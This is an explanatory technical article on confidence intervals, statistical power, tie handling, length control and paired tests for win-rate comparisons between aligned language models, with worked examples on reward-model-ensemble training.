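# Confidence intervals and statistical power for win-rate comparisons between aligned language models

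## What a win rate measures and where its noise comes from

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one language model's response to another's. Researchers use it mostly to compare aligned models, which are language models trained further on preferences or rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Much of what developers hope to improve this way, such as how well a model writes a letter of condolence, has no answer key, but a reader can still say which of two responses is better.

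### From prompts to a percentage

An evaluator starts with a list of prompts and collects one response to each from model A and one from model B. A judge, which can be a person but is now more often another language model, reads the prompt and both responses and returns a verdict: a win, a loss or a tie for A. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a study of how steady such judges are, uses the standard scoring, in which a win counts 1, a loss 0 and a tie one half. Writing W<sub>i</sub> for the verdict on prompt i, the win rate over n prompts is the plain average:

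$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i$$

The margin is the win rate minus 50%. Five wins, three losses and two ties on ten prompts give a win rate of 60% and a margin of 10 points.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares RLHF, DPO and ordinary supervised fine-tuning by win rate, and argues that the whole field should think in terms of win rates. Researchers also use win rates to test proposed remedies for reward overoptimization, in which training against a learned reward keeps raising that reward while real quality falls. The training reward therefore cannot show whether a remedy worked, and somebody has to compare the responses by another standard.

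Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried one such remedy. They trained five reward models on the same data and rewarded the language model conservatively, for instance by the lowest of the five scores. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. They tracked gold scores during training and also reported win rates against models trained on a single reward model. One conservative variant, which subtracts a penalty when the five reward models disagree, won 63.0 ± 3.1% of comparisons after reinforcement learning on noisy preference labels. The 3.1 is the standard deviation across the five single-reward-model opponents, not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The two are easy to confuse because papers use the same symbol for quite different kinds of variation.

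### The statistical vocabulary

If model A wins 58 of 100 prompts with no ties, another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The standard error is the standard deviation of the win rate across many such repetitions. For scores of 0 and 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual estimate, √(ŵ(1 − ŵ)/n), where ŵ is the observed win rate and n is the number of prompts. In this example, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points.

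A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so here it runs from 48.3% to 67.7%. The 95% means that if evaluators built many intervals this way, about 95 in 100 should contain the true win rate. The share that actually contains it is called the coverage, and it can fall well below 95% when the standard error omits a source of noise.

The p-value is the probability, if the two models are equally good, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. A split at least as uneven as 58 to 42, in either direction, occurs about 13% of the time between equal models, so p = 0.13. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

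A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5 in 100 comparisons between equally good models will produce one. A false negative is a real difference that the test misses, and power is the probability of catching it. If A's true win rate is 60%, which most people would consider a large difference, A needs at least 61 wins on 100 prompts for a significant result. The probability of that is only 46%, so the power is 46% and the false-negative rate is 54%.

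Intervals and p-values draw on the same data, but an interval also shows how large the difference might be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software package evalstats, emphasizes intervals over significance tests because people's trouble interpreting such tests is well documented. It particularly recommends intervals on the difference between two models, because comparing the models item by item cancels the noise they share.

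### Head-to-head and common-reference designs

In a head-to-head design, the judge compares A's response with B's on every prompt. Coste and colleagues compute their win rates this way. In a common-reference design, the judge compares A and B separately with a third model, and the evaluator compares the two resulting win rates. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark of 805 prompts, compares every model with the same GPT-4 version. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise evaluates DPO-trained models mainly by their win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

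Comparing models against a common reference is popular because it requires fewer comparisons. Ranking ten models head-to-head takes 45 sets of comparisons, while ranking them against a reference takes ten, plus one for each new model.

This design does not compare A and B directly. When both lose to a strong reference on a prompt, each scores 0, and the verdicts don't show which of the two responses was better. The gap between two reference win rates also measures something different from a head-to-head margin, and no general rule converts one into the other. In one of Ayyagari's AlpacaEval comparisons, two Llama models scored 39.6% and 39.3% against the GPT-4 reference, and their order switched in four of ten identical re-runs of the judge.

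On a leaderboard that compares every model with the same reference, each model's error bar shows the uncertainty of its score against that reference. This can badly misstate the uncertainty of the difference between two listed models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two similar models that both differ greatly from the reference. Each model's score against the reference varies a lot from prompt to prompt, but the difference between their scores varies little.

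### Five sources of variation

An evaluator could repeat any step of the procedure and get a somewhat different win rate. Running a step only once doesn't show how much variation it adds.

**Choice of prompts.** A win rate depends partly on which prompts were chosen. Measuring this variation directly would require new lists of similar prompts, with new responses and verdicts. Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a very large population, so the variation can be estimated from the spread of results within the existing list. The bootstrap estimates it by repeatedly redrawing prompts from that list with replacement. Re-running the same list never reveals this variation. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly, with no randomness in their answers. Each model's score would be the same on every re-run, but another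 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

**Sampled responses.** Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model gives different responses to the same prompt. To see the effect, both models must answer the same prompts again and the judge must assess the new pairs. Miller and Wang both split the variance of an average score into a part from the prompts and a part from what happens within a prompt:

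$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here x is a prompt's expected score over all the responses the models might give, and σ² is the variance of the score around that expectation. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second term, while using more prompts reduces both terms.

A language-model judge can return different verdicts on the same pair of responses. To isolate this variation, Ayyagari generated each response once, stored it, and ran every comparison ten times. The judges ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, but two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. Ayyagari suspects rounding effects in batched computation and the way cloud services route requests, but did not test the causes.

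**Choice of judge.** Repeated calls to one judge do not show what another judge would have preferred. To find that out, the evaluator has to change the judge model or its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority-preferred response in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is tiny, but the result fits with Ayyagari's larger one. Ayyagari checked 15 orderings between models that one would expect from their makers' tiers or earlier rankings. Of these, 12 held in every re-run of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge that assessed them.

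More prompts do not help with this source. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, make the point with a formula for the variance of a benchmark score from n prompts, m responses per prompt and K judges picked at random from a panel of P:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

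The first three terms shrink as n grows. The last does not depend on n, and only adding judges reduces it. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance to this term when one judge scores one response per question.

That percentage should not be carried over to win rates, because the MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and a judge who is equally lenient towards every model shifts all the scores without changing who wins. A judge's preference for a particular model still affects the win rate. In the same data, for example, the Qwen model tied for first place under its own judging but came last by the panel's average. Averaging over the full panel does not remove a preference that all its members share.

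Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that if the standard error ignores the choice of judge and instructions, more data narrow the interval without moving it closer to the value that a broader set of judges would give. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of responses, the coverage of such 95% intervals fell as the number of comparisons rose.

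**Training run.** Training also involves random choices, which are fixed by a number called the training seed. Measuring their effect requires retraining the model from the same starting point with a different seed and repeating the evaluation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) lists what differed between such runs: the order of the training data, the initial values of the small set of added weights that training adjusts, and the responses the model sampled during reinforcement learning. For RLHF, a full repetition also includes retraining the reward model, which has its own seed. Coste and colleagues got five different reward models from identical data by changing only the seed.

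*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats these re-runs as the control condition of an experiment. If re-running the same recipe gives scores several points apart, that variation is enough to explain a gap of the same size between two recipes. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show, and adding prompts would not have reduced it.

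### Three claims that need different error bars

The claim an evaluator wants to make determines which of these sources of noise the error bar should include. In the table, a checkpoint is the saved state of a model from one training run.

| Claim | Variation the error bar has to cover |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint wins on these prompts | Sampled responses and judge verdicts |
| This checkpoint wins on prompts of this kind | The same, plus the choice of prompts |
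| This method produces better models | The same again, plus the training run |

In every row, the choice of judge has to be added unless the claim names the judge ("according to Gemini 2.5 Pro").

A claim about these prompts alone is seldom interesting. Wang compares it to a driving theory test with published questions, where the goal is to pass those exact questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions, and calculates a separate interval for each. The intervals for the wider set are larger, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. If an evaluator reports one interval without saying which quantity it describes, most readers will assume the more general claim.

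The most visible error in the literature is concluding that a method is better because it produced a better checkpoint. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself. For each of seven text-labeling tasks, they trained 100,000 neural networks with identical code and settings, changing only the seed, and split them into two groups as if they came from rival methods. If a standard significance test with a threshold of 0.05 is testing the methods, it should find a difference between single runs in about 5% of cases. It found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task.

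Reimers and Gurevych argue that the test often correctly identified the better of two trained networks, and that the mistake was to credit the method for the difference. Their networks were small by present standards, so the percentages may not transfer to language models, but the reasoning does. The problem also persists. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), self-training by majority vote raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others.

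### The running example

In this invented example, a research team wants to claim that training against an ensemble of reward models reduces reward overoptimization. It trains one policy (the usual name for a language model under reinforcement learning) against a single reward model and another against an ensemble, with one training run each. Both policies then give one response to each of 805 prompts, and a language-model judge compares each pair of responses head-to-head once. The ensemble policy wins on 435 prompts and loses on 370, with no ties, so its win rate is 54.0%, a margin of 4.0 points over 50%. The team also ran nine other evaluations of the same two policies.

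## Derivation: how many prompts a head-to-head comparison needs

Two equally good policies can win different numbers of prompts out of 805 by chance. To judge whether 435 wins is evidence that one policy is better, the research team has to know how much the count varies by chance alone. In a head-to-head design without ties, a few lines of algebra give that variation.

### The standard error and the interval

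Let p be the true win rate, the share of wins that the ensemble policy would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. Each verdict is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. A win lies 1 − p above the average and a loss lies p below it, so the variance of a single verdict is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent verdicts add up, so the number of wins on n prompts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into a win rate and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

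$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true p is unknown, so evaluators use the observed win rate instead. For 435 wins on 805 prompts, the win rate is 54.0% and its standard error is 1.76 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.4 points, on each side, from about 50.6% to 57.5%.

The p-value uses the standard error for equally good policies, 0.5/√805, which is again 1.76 points. The observed margin is 2.29 times as large, and a normal distribution has about 2.2% of its mass at least that many standard deviations from its mean in either direction, so p is about 0.022. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.024.

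The interval covers noise from the choice of prompts, the sampled responses and the judge calls, because each prompt has its own responses and judge calls. It does not cover variation from the choice of judge or the training run, so it supports a claim only about these two checkpoints, as scored by this judge.

It also assumes that the prompts are independent and numerous enough for the normal approximation to work. With a few dozen prompts, or a win rate close to 0% or 100%, other intervals have coverage closer to the nominal level.

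### From a margin to a number of prompts

Before running a comparison, a team can use the same standard error to calculate how many prompts it needs. The product p(1 − p) barely changes near 50%, falling only from 0.25 at 50% to 0.24 at 60%. The standard error is therefore close to 1/(2√n) for any margin small enough to be hard to detect.

Suppose the true margin is d. A test with a threshold of 0.05 declares a result significant when the observed margin exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed margins scatter around d, so if d sat exactly at that cut-off, only half of all evaluations would clear it. For 80% of them to clear it, d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Adding the two distances gives

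$$d = \frac{z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta}}{2\sqrt{n}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{4d^2}$$

Here z<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance test, and z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. Miller derives a more general formula in the same way, with the variance of the score differences in place of ¼. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* (Lee, 2026) gives the binary version for human votes.

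With the constants worked out, n is about 1.96/d² for 80% power and 2.63/d² for 90%, where d is a fraction, so 4 points is 0.04. (That the first constant equals the familiar 1.96 is a coincidence.)

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 53% | 2,180 | 2,920 |
| 54% | 1,230 | 1,640 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |

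Small improvements take many prompts to confirm, because halving the margin over 50% quadruples the number needed. The expected surplus of wins over an even split grows in proportion to the number of prompts, n, but the chance variation grows only with √n. On 805 prompts, the standard deviation of the number of wins is about 14. A true win rate of 54% adds about 32 wins to an even split, and a true 52% adds only 16. With four times as many prompts, the 52% policy's surplus rises to 64 wins and the standard deviation to 28, which gives the same ratio as 54% on the original 805.

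The hard part of using the formula is choosing a value for d. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's worked example, a pilot win rate of 56% on 50 judgments implies that about 731 are needed for 90% power. But the 95% interval around that pilot result runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, fewer than 70 judgments would be enough, while at 50% there would be no difference to detect. A pilot of 50 judgments can therefore show little beyond whether the margin is very large.

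*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends computing power for a range of plausible values instead. A team can also base the sample size on the smallest margin that would change its decision. If nobody would switch training methods for less than 3 points, the evaluation needs about 2,180 prompts, whatever the pilot showed.

For designs that don't fit the formula, Card and colleagues describe a simulation that works for almost any test. The evaluator assumes a true effect, such as a 53% win rate, generates thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, and runs the intended test on each. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. *How Many Samples Do We Need* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, an open-source Python library that runs such simulations and estimates minimum detectable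 differences.

### What a barely significant result says about power

On 805 prompts, the ensemble policy needs at least 431 wins, or 53.5%, for a significant result. If its true win rate is 54%, it will average 435 wins, about four above the cut-off, with a standard deviation of 14. It will therefore reach significance about 62% of the time. If its true win rate is 52%, it will average 419 wins and reach significance about 20% of the time. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is 4.9 points.

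The team's significant result in the running example doesn't show that 805 prompts were enough. Card and colleagues point out that a significant difference does not imply a high-powered experiment. A comparison with 20% power still reaches significance one time in five, and when it does, the team sees an interval that excludes 50%, just as a well-powered team usually would.

Some researchers put the observed margin into the power formula. Card and colleagues advise against this "post-hoc" power analysis, and it is useless here because it only converts the p-value to another scale. A p-value of 0.05 always becomes a power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.022 always becomes a little over 60%. The 62% above is the power if the true win rate is 54%, and the team cannot know that it is.

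### Why significant results exaggerate

On 805 prompts, a win for the ensemble policy is significant only if the observed margin is at least 3.5 points. If the true margin is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a Type M error (M for magnitude) and measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A significant result in the wrong direction is a Type S error (S for sign).

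For a head-to-head comparison on 805 prompts, the binomial model gives these approximate values:

| True win rate | Power | Average size of a significant margin | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| 52% | 20% | 4.5 points | 2.2 |
| 54% | 62% | 5.1 points | 1.3 |
| 55% | 81% | 5.6 points | 1.1 |

The third column hardly changes because a significant result will typically show a margin of 4 to 6 points whether the true margin is 1 point or 5. The size of a significant margin is therefore weak evidence of the true margin, and a reader who suspects that the ensemble is worth 2 points has no reason to revise that estimate because of the reported 4.0. If the true win rate is 51%, about one significant result in 15 would favor the wrong policy. At 52%, about one in 200 would, so exaggeration is a much bigger worry than a reversed sign at these sample sizes.

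Smaller samples detect a real preference less often and exaggerate it more when they do. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 65% of people prefer dialog system B. A sample of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time and exaggerates it slightly. A sample of 25 detects it about 30% of the time. At least 18 of the 25 (72%) have to choose B for a significant result, and the significant samples average about 76%.

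The exaggeration comes from selecting results for statistical significance. If the team had committed to publishing whatever it found, the win rate would be an unbiased estimate, and 54.0% would be as likely to be too low as too high. But if the team publishes only when p is below 0.05, or if readers pay attention only then, the margins readers notice will on average be too large. Repeating the evaluation on new prompts and reporting the result whether or not it is significant removes the bias. The new evaluation needs about 1,230 prompts for 80% power if the true win rate is 54%, and about 4,900 if it is 52%.

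Not everybody thinks these ratios belong in routine practice. Gelman and Carlin recommended calculating them both before and after collecting data. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as later saying that their value is fundamentally rhetorical, and expresses surprise that Gelman would not use the method in practice. The main difficulty, which Gelman and Carlin acknowledged, is that the calculation requires a plausible true effect from outside the data. In the running example, the team cannot tell from the table which row applies. The table does show that taking the 4.0 points at face value amounts to assuming that the true margin is at the large end.

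### Ties

The running example has no ties, but real comparisons often do. Among Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee finds a median tie rate of 11.4%. The median rises to 21.1% for pairs within 10 points of an even split, which are the hardest to tell apart.

Evaluators usually either count a tie as half a win or drop it. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 440 wins, 360 losses and 200 ties. Counting ties as half gives a win rate of 54.0%, with a standard error of 1.41 points. Dropping them leaves 440 wins on 800 prompts, or 55.0%, with a standard error of 1.76 points. Both win rates are 2.84 standard errors above 50%, so the evidence against equality is the same.

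This holds for any tie rate as long as the win rate is near 50%. Let w, l and t be the shares of wins, losses and ties. With half credit, the margin is (w − l)/2. A tie sits at the midpoint and adds almost nothing to the variance, which falls from ¼ to about (1 − t)/4. Without the ties, the margin grows to (w − l)/(2(1 − t)), but only n(1 − t) verdicts remain. In both cases, the margin divided by its standard error comes to

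$$z = \frac{(w-l)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1-t}}$$

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives the wrong standard error when ties receive half credit, because it assumes that every score is 0 or 1. In the example, it gives 1.58 points, which is about 12% too large. Miller criticizes the Llama 3 technical report for applying this formula to fractional scores, and recommends dividing the sample standard deviation of the scores by √n instead. The error is largest when every prompt is a tie, as when AlpacaEval's documentation compares the reference model with its own responses. Its table reports a win rate of 50.0% and a standard error of 0.0, because every prompt scores one half, while the binary formula would give a standard error of 1.8 points.

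Lee takes a less favorable view of half credit. Counting ties this way reduced the margin at the 10th percentile of Arena pairs from 13.3 to 10.5 points, and Lee reports that this raises the required number of judgments from 186 to 300. (Both counts are about a quarter higher than Lee's own formula gives for those margins.) The increase follows the inverse square of the margin and does not account for the smaller variance under half credit. The count of 186 also includes only decisive judgments, although an evaluator has to collect the tied ones as well. After correcting for both problems, half credit and dropping ties require about the same number of prompts.

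How ties are counted still matters for reading results and planning comparisons. With 20% ties, a 4-point margin with half credit corresponds to 5 points without the ties, so win rates from papers with different rules aren't comparable. At the same tie rate, detecting a half-credit margin of 4 points at 80% power takes about 980 prompts, but detecting 4 points among decisive verdicts takes about 1,530, because the fifth of prompts that end in ties contribute nothing. Counting ties as losses would give the better policy in the first example a win rate of 44%.

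### When the test finds no difference

Suppose another team compares the same kind of policies on 200 prompts and gets 104 wins, or 52%, with p = 0.57. It might write that the ensemble "performs on par with" the single reward model. But the 95% interval runs from 45.1% to 58.9%, so the data are compatible with the ensemble being ahead by 8 points or behind by nearly 5. A test this small would usually fail to detect a true win rate of 54%. Lee argues that such inconclusive results should often be read as a sign of too few judgments, and that a team that cannot collect the required number should report its comparison as underpowered.

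To show that two policies are about equal, a team has to reject the hypothesis that they differ by a meaningful amount. In an equivalence test, it first fixes a margin Δ that it considers too small to matter, say 3 percentage points. It then tests the hypothesis that the true win rate is 47% or lower and the hypothesis that it is 53% or higher. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it may conclude that the true win rate lies between 47% and 53%. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely within that range, because each test leaves out 5% on its own side.

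The 52% on 200 prompts fails this test easily, with a 90% interval from 46.2% to 57.8%. Even 805 prompts are far too few. The interval extends 2.9 points to each side, so only 402 or 403 wins would fit, and two truly equal policies produce one of those counts about 6% of the time. For an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the policies really are equal, the team needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{4\Delta^2} \approx \frac{2.14}{\Delta^2}$$

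For 3 points, that is about 2,380 prompts, slightly more than the 2,180 needed to detect a true 3-point margin. Showing that a remedy for reward overoptimization does not reduce ordinary quality therefore takes at least as many prompts as showing that it helps.

The team has to fix Δ before it sees the results. Otherwise it can choose a Δ just wide enough to contain the interval and declare equivalence with any amount of data. The team also has to justify its choice, because statistics alone can't determine whether a 3-point difference matters. Two policies can differ significantly and still be equivalent. For example, a win rate of 51% on 20,000 prompts has a 95% interval from 50.3% to 51.7%, which excludes 50% but falls within a Δ of 3 points.

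### Probability scores

AlpacaEval 2 does not ask its judge for a plain verdict. It reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to each answer, so a response might score 0.7 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and the win rate is the average of these values. The binary standard error no longer applies. For scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, the variance is largest when every score is 0 or 1, so √(p(1 − p)/n) gives an upper limit. The correct standard error is s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation of the scores, and the sample-size formula becomes

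$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false exam in which the probability of the correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those probabilities have a variance of 1/12, and rounding each one to 0 or 1 raises the variance to 1/4. If a judge's probabilities were spread the same way, verdicts would need three times as many prompts to detect the same margin, or about 1,230 instead of 410 for 4 points at 80% power.

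But the margin often won't stay the same. Rounding a 0.6 to a 1 exaggerates a mild preference, so verdicts can show a wider margin than probabilities, which offsets some of the difference in variance. The two averages can even favor different models. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.55 on 60 prompts and 0.10 on the other 40. If the judge always picks the likelier answer, A wins 60% of the verdicts, but A's average probability is 37%. A paper should specify which average it reports, and the standard error must be for that average.

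### Length-controlled win rates

Judges tend to prefer longer responses, and aligned models often learn to write them. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the benchmark's own reference model had a win rate of 22.9% against its normal responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their remedy estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of equal length. It uses a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For model m, reference model b and prompt x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m is

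$$q = \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\mathrm{length}}{\mathrm{sd}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms stand for overall quality, and φ for the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so an extra thousand characters matter less when the length gap is already large. The last term accounts for how difficult prompt x is for the reference model. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γ once from all models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. They then set the length term to zero, predict a probability for each of the 805 prompts, and average the predictions.

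This makes the win rate considerably less sensitive to length. The reference model's win rate now varies only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rises from 0.94 to 0.98, although the bootstrap p-value for this increase is 0.07, based on 38 models.

The 805 values in the final average are predictions from one fitted curve, so the usual standard error does not apply. If the estimate of θ is too high, all 805 predictions are too high together, and their spread does not reflect this error. If the prompt term were zero for some model, every prediction would be identical and s/√n would give a standard error of exactly zero, even though the win rate still depends on noisy verdicts.

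An evaluator also cannot use the raw win rate's standard error for the length-controlled score. Accounting for prompt difficulty can make the adjusted estimate more precise, but separating quality from length can make it less precise, particularly if one model nearly always writes longer responses. The regression must then estimate the outcome at equal lengths from few examples with similar lengths. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a possible robustness problem with the length-controlled score. One of its fine-tuned models wrote responses averaging 1,883 characters longer than those of its starting model, and still gained 7.0 points after length control. With lengths that far apart, the gain depends heavily on the shape of the curve the regression assumes.

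The evaluator can bootstrap the standard error by refitting the regression on a thousand or more resampled sets of 805 prompts and taking the standard deviation of the resulting length-controlled win rates. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but makes an exception for complicated estimators, and the length-controlled win rate is one. Refitting is essential because resampling only the 805 finished predictions would treat the coefficients as known. Keeping the prompt difficulties γ fixed also treats estimates as known, but it is a smaller shortcut and easier to defend when the difficulties come from over a hundred other models.

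The same reasoning applies to the style control that LMSYS (2024) introduced for Chatbot Arena. It adds response length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. The adjusted scores are regression coefficients, so their uncertainty has to be estimated from the whole regression.

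Even a correct bootstrap assumes that the regression has the right form. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters. These responses scored 3.7% on the raw benchmark, 25.9% with length control, and 12.2% after the researchers added a mild penalty on large values of φ. Resampling prompts would not reveal the gap between the last two scores, because every resample uses the same regression.

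## Derivation: paired tests and clustered standard errors

The prompt counts calculated so far apply only when a judge compares two models directly on unrelated prompts. Many published comparisons instead compare each model with a third on the same prompts, and many prompt sets contain groups of related prompts. Ignoring the shared prompts usually makes the standard error too large, and ignoring the groups usually makes it too small.

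### A head-to-head verdict is already paired

In a paired analysis, the evaluator compares two models prompt by prompt, so the shared effect of a prompt's difficulty cancels out. A head-to-head judge already makes this comparison, because each verdict concerns two responses to the same prompt. The evaluator therefore has a single list of verdicts and only has to test whether their mean differs from one half.

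The sign test drops the ties and tests whether wins and losses are equally likely among the remaining verdicts. For the running example, this is the exact binomial calculation that gave p = 0.024. A one-sample t-test divides the margin by s/√n, the standard error already used for half-credit ties and probability scores, and gives p = 0.022.

A two-sample test would be a mistake here because it treats the two win rates as independent. The ensemble policy won 54.0% of the prompts and its rival 46.0%, and every win for one is a loss for the other, so whenever chance raises one win rate, it lowers the other by the same amount. For the difference of 8.1 points, a two-sample test would give a standard error of 2.5 points and a p-value of about 0.001. The correct standard error is twice that of a single win rate, or 3.5 points, which brings the p-value back to 0.022.

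### Two win rates against a common reference

In a common-reference design, each prompt produces two verdicts: a<sub>i</sub> for model A against the reference and b<sub>i</sub> for model B against the reference. The analyst can compare the two averages as if they came from separate experiments, or first take the difference D<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub> on each prompt. Both routes give the same estimated gap, but the standard errors differ. Writing μ for the true means and multiplying out the square,

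$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{E}\big[((a-\mu_A)-(b-\mu_B))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The standard error of the gap is √(Var(D)/n). An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance, which is positive whenever A and B tend to beat the reference on the same prompts.

Suppose the two win rates are near 50% and differ by 5 points. Each verdict has a variance of about ¼, so if the verdicts have correlation r, Var(D) is (1 − r)/2. The number of prompts for 80% power is then

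$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1-r)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570\,(1-r)$$

The comparison requires about 1,570 prompts with no correlation and 785 with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation cannot reach 1, because two models with different win rates must receive different verdicts on some prompts. For a 5-point gap near 50%, the maximum correlation is about 0.90, at which 150 prompts would be enough.

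Detecting a 55% head-to-head win rate also takes 785 prompts, because the variance per prompt is ¼ in both cases. The two 5-point differences are still different quantities.

Miller shows that the covariance comes entirely from prompts that are easy or hard for both models, because the randomness in one model's responses is independent of the randomness in the other's. (A stored reference response adds a little more, since a weak one helps both models.) Miller calls the resulting precision "free" and recommends that technical reports publish the correlation between the models' scores. Given the two standard errors and the correlation, any reader can then compute

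$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

One of Miller's worked examples contains a mistake. For two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula cuts it by half, to 1/12. Miller then uses 1/9 to calculate that 969 questions are needed for a 3-point difference, and on that basis suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. With 1/12, the answer is about 730.

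### McNemar's test, the paired t-test and the paired bootstrap

Suppose the research team had compared each policy with a common reference on 200 prompts, with these results:

| | Single-model policy beats reference | Single-model policy loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble policy beats reference** | 80 | 33 | 113 |
| **Ensemble policy loses** | 17 | 70 | 87 |
| **Total** | 97 | 103 | 200 |

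The ensemble policy's win rate against the reference is 56.5% and the other policy's is 48.5%, a gap of 8 points. The two policies received the same verdict on 150 prompts. These concordant prompts give no evidence about which policy is ahead. The other 50 prompts are discordant and split 33 to 17 in favor of the ensemble policy.

McNemar's test is a sign test on the discordant prompts. If the policies were equally good, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to favor either one. With b prompts favoring the first policy and c favoring the second, the approximate version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here the statistic is 16²/50 = 5.12, which gives p = 0.024. The exact version uses the binomial distribution and gives p = 0.033.

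The paired t-test uses all 200 differences, of which 33 are +1, 17 are −1 and 150 are 0. Their mean is 0.08 and their standard deviation is 0.495, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points, a 95% interval of 1.1 to 14.9 points, and a p-value of 0.023. Unlike McNemar's test, the paired t-test still works when ties receive half credit and differences can also be +½ or −½.

For the paired bootstrap, the evaluator resamples the 200 prompts, keeping both verdicts for each prompt together, and computes the gap. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval, here roughly 1 to 15 points. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, also computes a p-value from this kind of bootstrap by doubling the share of gaps that fall on the less common side of zero.

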